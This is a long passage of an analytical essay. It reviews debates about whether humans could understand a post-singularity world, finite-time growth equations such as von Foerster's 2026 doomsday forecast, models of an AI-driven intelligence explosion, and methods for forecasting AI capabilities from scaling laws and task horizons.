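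However, universality concerns what a machine can carry out, and carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing the language. Very simple devices are also universal if they have enough memory, and hardly anyone believes they understand anything. Hanson was willing to say that some "really stupid" computer systems could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail. But people who ask whether they could understand a posthuman seem to want much more than the ability to store a statement in the right form and draw conclusions from it.

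The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a stronger argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He claims that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand. If another mind grasped something we could not only because it had more speed or memory, we could make up the difference with computers, as we already do with writing. If it had some quality of thought that no such aid could supply, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and Deutsch regards believing this as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

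The part about speed and memory is plausible, at least in principle. The part about the supernatural is weaker, because an explanation can be beyond one kind of mind without being supernatural. Goldfish can't understand tides, for example, but tides have a natural explanation. Deutsch would answer that goldfish can't explain anything, while humans have crossed the threshold into explaining things, and that there is no higher threshold. He may be right. His claim resembles the claim that computers come in a universal kind, which computer scientists support with precise definitions and proofs. Nobody has a comparable theory of explanation, so his claim about minds is a conjecture.

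### Explanations too long to follow

Even if Sullivan and Deutsch are right, an explanation that a person could understand in principle might be too long for her to read, and so as useless to her as one she could not understand at all. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for sixty years, reads about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest full explanation of some posthuman institution were a trillion words long, reading it would take about 380 such lifetimes.

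Speed makes this worse, because a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do gets through a thousand years of human thought each year, and a human trying to keep up falls further behind. Sullivan accepted that such beings could "swamp us all", and that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold.

Hanson replied that only individuals have such limits. Groups understand things that none of their members do, and they run systems too complex for any one person to manage. Sullivan made a similar point on the mailing list, repeating the saying that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Yet people design, repair and fly the aircraft, because each understands one part and trusts colleagues with the rest. This depends on the subject dividing into parts that make sense separately, and on people having time to study those parts before the design changes. They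 might not have that time if superhuman engineers revised everything weekly.

A proof from 2016 gives a fairly clear picture of what partial understanding would be like. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to work out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. Mathematicians understand the question, the answer and the method, which divides the problem into a huge number of cases and eliminates each one. A separate program checked the result. But the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, so no human can read all of it, and it gives no short reason why the limit falls where it does. People in a post-singularity world might be in this position much of the time, with good grounds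 to trust a result but no understanding of why it holds.

Some machine-made mathematics is easy for people to follow. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found its solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. But this is weak evidence about superhuman work, because people wrote those problems for teenagers and already knew that readable solutions existed.

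A test with chess players bears more directly on Hanson's claim that someone could explain new concepts to us. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and became far stronger than any human. They searched its internal workings for ideas that did not appear in human games and chose positions to illustrate them. Four leading grandmasters tried such positions, studied the program's choices, and then did better on new positions involving the same ideas. So experts could learn at least some of the program's superhuman chess knowledge. But four players is a small sample, and the researchers had kept only ideas that they could teach to another program. The result gives little indication of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would fail that check.

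### Knowing what such a world contains and knowing how it feels

Bostrom accepted the goldfish comparison in one respect. He imagined that we knew which value would govern the future, for example that posthumans would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. We might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve this. Even if we could, we might have no intuitive idea of what living in such a world would be like, because we have never had such intense experiences, just as a person deaf from birth can master the physics of sound and still not know what a string quartet sounds like.

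Bostrom thought that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, and that we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour and even of their thinking. This seems right, and such predictions are enough for some purposes. An engineer estimating posthumans' energy use, for example, can ignore what their lives feel like. But someone deciding whether to help bring that world about has to consider the experiences in it, because they largely determine whether it would be a good world. She would have to take their quality on trust or infer it from her own much milder experiences.

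### Why Vinge kept his intuition

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition came mainly from imagining what posthumans would be made of. The parts of a distributed computer system can exchange data at widely varying rates, and engineers can copy, merge and shut down those parts. If some of them had human-level minds, Vinge thought, the idea of a self that persists over time would become strange. In the 1993 essay he had suggested that even our notions of good and evil might stop making sense, because they assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate only through slow channels such as speech.

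These are serious reasons to expect posthuman life to be strange. They are less convincing as evidence that people could not understand it, because Vinge explained them in ordinary English and his readers followed him. Hanson made much the same reply, writing that Vinge had used our present concepts of mind to see how different future minds might be in the first place. Vinge's description cannot give readers any sense of how it would feel to merge with a copy of oneself, which is the gap that Bostrom described.

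Vinge also said that he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. Much of the human mind's activity is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. Its conscious part might be no deeper than ours, while an enormous unconscious part supplied what Vinge called extraordinarily good "intuition". Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, and people might even be able to talk to it. They would have trouble following its reasons, which it might not be able to follow itself.

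None of this changed Vinge's mind for good. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, contains a March 2008 interview in which he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He again used the example of a goldfish, which could not have understood the interview. But he added that the question might be moot if people became smarter themselves on the way. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that the transition would seem smooth to anyone taking part in it, as Moravec himself intended to do.

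Alexander Chislenko, one of the 1998 commentators, preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" for a similar reason, because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought it had already arrived for most people. Vinge had agreed in 1998 that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but he doubted that this would still be the same person. A four-cell embryo grows into a child who is, in a sense, an enhanced embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had got on in life. If Vinge was right, Moravec's plan ensures that somebody will understand the later world, but not that Moravec will. It also does nothing for the people the original question was about, those who remain as they are.

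### "Mu", and the complaint about unknowability

Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave the most extreme answer in the 1998 debate. He answered the question "What will life be like after the Singularity?" with "Mu", a Zen Buddhist word that here means the question has no answer because it rests on a false assumption. He argued that people who ask it imagine the present world with a few changes. But their background assumptions come from evolution, everyday physics and the strategies of mortal beings, and he believed that none of those would survive. Damien Broderick, who had written a book on the singularity, was slightly more hopeful. He thought that game theory and the laws of physics might be the only old lessons that still applied.

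Yudkowsky did not stick to "Mu" even within the same essay. He predicted that human bodies and society would vanish, that superintelligences might rebuild the Earth and the Sun as computing machinery, and that they would be better than we are at discovering what is morally good, if there is any such truth to discover. His argument for wanting the singularity rested mostly on the last prediction. In *Singularity Analysis*, another early essay, he denied that he was advocating unknowability. He later rejected outright the claim that we are totally ignorant about it, and developed the idea of Vingean uncertainty.

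In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, part of the open discussion, Yudkowsky (1998) complained that much of the argument was "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. He wanted people to argue about how a specific AI would work. This was a fair criticism of the analogies to goldfish and insects, though in 1998 nobody had a specific AI of the right kind to argue about.

Other participants worried more about how the word "unknowable" affected the discussion. Sandberg had observed that many conversations ended once someone said we cannot predict anything about the post-singularity world, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson reported that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who attempted an analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke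 the fans. Bostrom's complaint about a mental block was much the same.

Hanson pointed out in *Re: The Singularity* that the people who used "unknowable" to end the discussion were also making a mistake in reasoning. Even if we knew nothing about a subject, we might still learn something by thinking about it. Ruling out the inquiry requires an argument that it must fail, and Vinge had said that he did not have one.

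Vinge replied to his fans that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, if the takeoff was slow, doing so was "a matter of life and death". In a slow takeoff, humans would still make many of the decisions while they could understand them, so people have a reason to study the transition even if they accept the goldfish comparison for what comes later.

By then Hanson and Vinge mostly agreed about comprehension. Hanson found it hard to object to Vinge's milder formula, "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants' world might be very difficult for us to envision if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman machines would appear within decades and cause a change of that size within a few more years. Hanson pointed out that growth had sped up enormously over the past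 hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. He asked Vinge for an analysis of how the speed of thought affects the speed of change. When Vinge restated his general position instead, Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

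## Growth equations that run to infinity

When Robin Hanson asked Vernor Vinge how the speed of thought affects the speed of change, he was asking for something like a growth model. Researchers had built such models before and have built many since. In some, population, output or machine intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Vinge said he did not mean "singularity" in this sense, but these equations are the most literal example of a forecast running out, because they give no values after that date.

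### How an equation reaches infinity

Let Y be the size of an economy, and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = a·Y^(1+b)

where a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is a·Y^b, so b measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If b is 0, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles.

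To solve the equation when b is not 0, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from the starting size Y₀ at time zero. This gives

Y₀^(−b) − Y^(−b) = a·b·t

and therefore

Y = (Y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

If b is above zero, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = Y₀^(−b)/(a·b), when Y becomes infinite. Today's growth rate g equals a·Y₀^b, so that moment is 1/(b·g) years away. If b is zero or less, Y never becomes infinite.

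If growth starts at 3 per cent a year, output becomes infinite after about 33 years if b is 1, 67 years if b is 0.5 and 133 years if b is 0.25. Output can reach infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. When b is 1, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and all the remaining doublings together take about four years.

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the date marks a failure of the model rather than an event. The equation must stop being true at some earlier point, but we can't work out when from the equation itself. With b at 1, the economy is only 33 times its present size a year before the date, but about 12,000 times a day before. Someone could accept the equation as a fair guide to the next thirty years and reject everything it implies about the last few months before the date. In *The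 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends such models on these grounds. He doubts that anyone working on them expects a real quantity to become infinite, and thinks a model can succeed by fitting a limited stretch of history better than an exponential does.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation of this kind for world population in the journal *Science*. They argued that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because the flies compete for food, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its difficulties. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that b was almost exactly 1. In their best fit, population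 became infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The title of their article gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that this is also von Foerster's 115th birthday.

Von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He wanted to draw attention to population growth and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. His forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

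The three researchers were impressed by how stable their date was. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But this shows only that later data kept fitting the same curve, and is no evidence that growth would follow it to the end.

The date has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*. For three decades the equation was surprisingly accurate, and its main fault was underestimating the population. For mid-1975 it gives 3.6 billion people, when there were about 4.1 billion. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a follow-up article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the curve in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), although Willms,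 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. The gap then widened fast. The equation gives 7 billion for mid-2000, when there were just over 6 billion, and 29 billion for mid-2020, when there were just under 8 billion. For the date one year before doomsday, it gives 179 billion.

The growth rate stopped rising long before population fell below the equation's predictions. It peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The equation needs the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993, but the actual rate reached only about 2 per cent. Because population had been growing faster than the equation required, it stayed above the predicted level for another thirty years. A population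 count in 1987 would therefore have seemed to support the forecast, even though its central assumption had been false for two decades.

The assumption failed because people behave differently when they become healthier and richer. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, sanitation and food had driven growth by keeping more children alive. Parents later chose to have fewer children, especially as contraception and city life spread. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut von Foerster wanted, but it fell without a worldwide peoplo-stat. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The economist Javier Birchenall said in *Science* that the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Popper had earlier criticised forecasters for treating trends as laws.

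Even a good fit to the population record only roughly determines when the equation reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an adjustable version of the equation and notes that, with a slightly different exponent, a doomsday around 2100 also fits the record reasonably well.

### Two million years of economic growth

Economists have found a similar pattern in output. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a model to estimates of gross world product, the world economy's total output, since 10,000 BCE. The model adds random shocks to the growth equation, so a plague or a change of climate could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. It therefore gives a probability distribution over possible histories. Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, the median date at which output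 becomes infinite is 2047.

The shocks leave the explosion almost certain. Roodman's preferred estimate puts the probability that output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the equation is right, and most of the doubt is about that assumption. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, with b at 0.55, the simple formula gives an infinite economy around 2069, some two decades after Roodman's median. The gap suggests that recent growth has been slower than predicted by his curve, which is fitted to the whole of history.

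Another reason for caution is that the historical record is smoother than the model predicts. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but only a fifth would if its random shocks were the right size. The record may be this smooth partly because scholars had to estimate ancient output from very little evidence.

Roodman does not think output will become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks output may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He also points out that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Many people can use an idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers, its machines and its stock of ideas more than doubles its output. Standard models produce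 steady growth only because economists build it into their assumptions.

In the world's richest economies, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years instead of accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to the same change that made the doomsday equation fail. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it if a richer world could buy more machine workers that also produce ideas. Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30 per cent a year, a threshold that can be passed without output ever becoming infinite.

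In 2000, Hanson fitted a different pattern, in which growth is exponential within each era and a faster mode takes over when a new era begins. He estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If the next change speeds growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Roodman reports that Hanson's fuller calculation gives a doubling time measured in days. No single mode ever reaches infinity, although an endless series of ever faster modes could. The method relies on only two past changes, which would be very little evidence even if scholars knew the dates and growth rates well.

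In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of a singularity instead of extrapolating from past growth. If information technology were replacing other inputs easily enough to make growth accelerate, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a rising share of income, among other changes. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the recent advances in AI. Such tests can also be late to detect an acceleration or a slowdown, because a change in the underlying process can take decades to show up in the totals, as happened with population.

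In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the theoretical conditions for two kinds of growth: growth that accelerates forever while output stays finite at every date, and growth that makes output infinite in finite time. Either can happen if machines take over enough of production or research. Both can fail to happen if some essential task stays slow, because that task then limits the whole economy. Suppose a job has two steps that take an hour each. A machine that does the first step instantly only doubles the number of jobs done in a day, and improving that machine further doesn't increase the number.

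### When AI does the research

The feedback loop that now worries people most is within AI research itself, not the whole economy. AI systems write better software for AI, which gives researchers better AI systems, which write better software still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can use a better program at once but needs a factory to make a better chip.

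They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research effort, and assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. The parameter β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Once AI systems do all the research, research effort E grows in proportion to the software level A, either because the same computers can run more copies or because each copy is more capable. dA/dt then becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation from the beginning of the section with b equal to λ − β.

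The outcome therefore depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.5, a doubling of software quality doubles the machine workforce, and the larger workforce can support one and a half further doublings, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, the larger workforce supports only three-quarters of a doubling, so each doubling takes longer than the last, though progress never quite stops in this model. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

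Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data can't rule out a fade in those subfields.

If the central estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, since λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the subfields. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. If the equation continued to hold, software quality would become infinite at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their equation breaks down in this limit.

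The λ value of 1.40 may be too high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research go 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so it matters more whether r is right.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. AI companies have been using much more computing power every year, and researchers may have credited better software with gains that came from better hardware, which would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. The data are also crude, since Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published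 papers in a subfield.

Forethought, a research organisation, published two models of this loop in 2025. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could well exceed 1 for AI software. In the second, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would follow if AI took over the research. They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. These probabilities depend heavily on judgement, because Davidson and Houlden had to choose a range for each unknown parameter before running the model.

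### How strong the loop is now

AI systems don't yet do all the research. By Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Whether the loop can keep accelerating at the present level of automation is therefore a separate question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an acceleration in AI progress could be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in human labour or computing power. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this requires each additional point to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16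 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a still more capable model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point. AI's effect on AI research therefore seems too weak to sustain the acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate. But they add that the effect of each point is probably rising.

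This conclusion is sensitive to their assumption that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. Another estimate they cite has it falling to a tenth each year. Putting that figure into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the requirement from 15 per cent to about 7, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. A slower estimate, that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, raises the requirement to about 18 per cent. The calculation is useful for organising measurements, but we can't yet use it to say with confidence whether AI research meets the requirement.

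The loop can be too weak today even if r is above 1, because r describes what happens after AI systems have taken over all the work. Human researchers still do much of it, and their number does not double when the software improves.

### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not, because improvements may become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. Hanson has long argued similarly that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so even if a machine is slightly better at design than its makers, the remaining improvements may be much harder. He also thinks innovation depends on many contributions from across an economy, so he doubts that a single project could race ahead alone.

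The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). One of his examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He argues that if research productivity falls this steeply, we have no reason to expect self-improving machines to keep improving faster and faster.

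Research can become much harder while r stays well above 1, because r depends on how fast results grow relative to difficulty. In this example, the 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. By the rough definition above, r for chips was therefore about 5. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the related point that progress can speed up in calendar time even though each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel or shared results save them from repeating what others have done.

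Thorstad has a better reply available, about what the researchers are measuring. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the computer's intelligence. If each doubling of hardware or software adds only a small, fixed amount of ability, exponential progress in hardware and software produces only steady progress in what the machine can do. The equations avoid this problem by measuring A as efficiency, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Ord notes that such a model describes a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. But a million copies of a mediocre researcher may not be able to do what one outstanding researcher could.

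A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop, however talented the researchers are, because they need it to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. If small experiments are a good guide to large systems, software alone might be enough. Chan and colleagues think the available data can't settle this. AI companies have the missing data or could collect it, but they publish little about how they divide their computing power between experiments and other uses.

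### Why each round takes time

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to finish training a system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether anything can become infinite.

Suppose AI ability, measured in some unit, starts at 1, and each three-month round adds the square of the current level. The level is 2 after one round, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it reaches about 3.3 million after the fifth round, at fifteen months. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the level is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds fit before it. The continuous version of the rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity at the end of the first three months, when the step-by-step version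 has only reached 2.

For the level to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how this could happen. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and AIs running on those computers do the research and then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take four years. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, even one second, the level can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round.

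Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can fall close to zero, and the largest training runs can now take three months or more. If he is right, there will be no intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. His result does not rule out the kind Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress happen in a few months. A forecaster who works in steps can therefore calculate an answer for every date, but some of the answers may be numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

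### How takeoff speed affects later dates

Nobody knows whether r is above 1, and any predicted date after the takeoff begins depends heavily on this. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems take over all AI research at the start of 2029, that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. The table shows when the software would be about a thousand times better (ten doublings) if r stays constant.

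| Returns to research effort (r) | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 20 months | 2030 |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months | 2032 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 months | 13 years | 2042 |

All three values of r lie within the 90 per cent intervals for two of Ho and Whitfill's three subfields. The starting date adds more uncertainty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an August 2025 survey by the evaluation organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (hardware combined with better algorithms) would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. These forecasts concern different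 events and come from different times, so averaging them would be a mistake, but they give some idea of how much informed people disagree.

Most claims about the later world concern medicine, factories or spacecraft, and better software is only the first step towards those. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, because a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, whereas a drug trial takes years. Chan and colleagues allow that even AI systems that are generally superior to people might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Politics could add more delay. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

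A prediction of what machines will have built by 2050 therefore depends on at least three uncertain quantities: when AI takes over AI research, how fast the software then improves, and how long the improvements take to change the physical world. Forecasting what happens ten years after AI takes over AI research removes only the first uncertainty. Claims about the order of events, or about what physics forbids, don't depend on any of the three.

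Forecasters can attach a margin of error to each of these quantities, but they usually calculate it by assuming that the model is sound. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their doomsday date a margin of five and a half years. They based it on how closely past populations followed their curve, so it did not account for the possibility that people would start having fewer children.

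## Forecasting the capabilities of future AI

The growth equations describe how quickly AI software might improve, but not what it will be able to do. People usually forecast its capabilities by extrapolating from measurements of existing systems. They can forecast fairly well how a model's predictions of text will improve with more computing power. They are less good at forecasting which abilities will follow, and worse still at forecasting how those abilities will affect the world.

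### From computing power to abilities

Developers train a large language model, the type of AI behind most chatbots, to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text. They measure its mistakes with a number called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log p, which is large when the model was confident and wrong. Developers average this over many words.

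*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) credits Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with larger models, more text or more computing power. A common version is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation in training. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimate E, A and α from small models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the rest of the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers can therefore train several cheap models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of a far more expensive one before paying for it.

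This forecast assumes that the training method stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers retrained models from scratch with different data and designs. The losses still followed smooth curves, but which curve depended mainly on the training data.

A forecaster can't tell from a model's loss whether the model can repair a program or translate a contract. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed data on how loss relates to performance on particular tasks. They found that the data closely fit a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

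Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities arrive suddenly. That year, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and which appear abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. If abilities do appear this way, researchers cannot predict them from tests on small models.

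In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness might be a mirage caused by the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently, with the same probability. If that probability is 70 per cent, the whole answer is right about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit this rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like the sudden appearance of an ability when only fully correct answers are counted.

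In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on two multiple-choice exams. They rescored partly trained models with smooth measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

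The dispute matters less for forecasting than it might seem. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth score, but people usually care about the abrupt one, because a program with a single wrong line may not run. If Du and colleagues are right that the tipping point lies at the same loss in every model, forecasters can predict it, but only after one model has reached it.

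Newer methods have made these predictions more accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts test accuracy directly from the training budget. This worked better than predicting the loss first and then the accuracy, because errors in the two steps compound. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also drops the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve, since some tasks improve with scale, others level off and a few get worse. It uses a neural network trained to continue each curve. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard formula.

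These are real advances, but they predict scores only on existing tests, and Krajewski and colleagues checked theirs only on models with up to 17 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. A curve fitted to the earlier stage of training also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Developers now get much of their progress in coding and mathematics from this later stage.

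### From abilities to effects

In early 2025, the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial with open-source software developers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that the developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI tools. AI systems were rapidly improving on coding tests at the time, so anyone who had used the test scores to predict the developers' productivity would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

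Part of the explanation is that tests are more clearly defined than jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. When METR's researchers judged AI agents' work as a whole rather than with automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. A system's effects also depend on whether anyone adopts it and what the law allows, which test scores don't measure.

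### Three projections of the task horizon

METR's best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers collect tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time skilled people doing them or estimate how long they would take. Each system then tries each task several times. METR (2026), in a post on its statistical assumptions, gives a formula that amounts to

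p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

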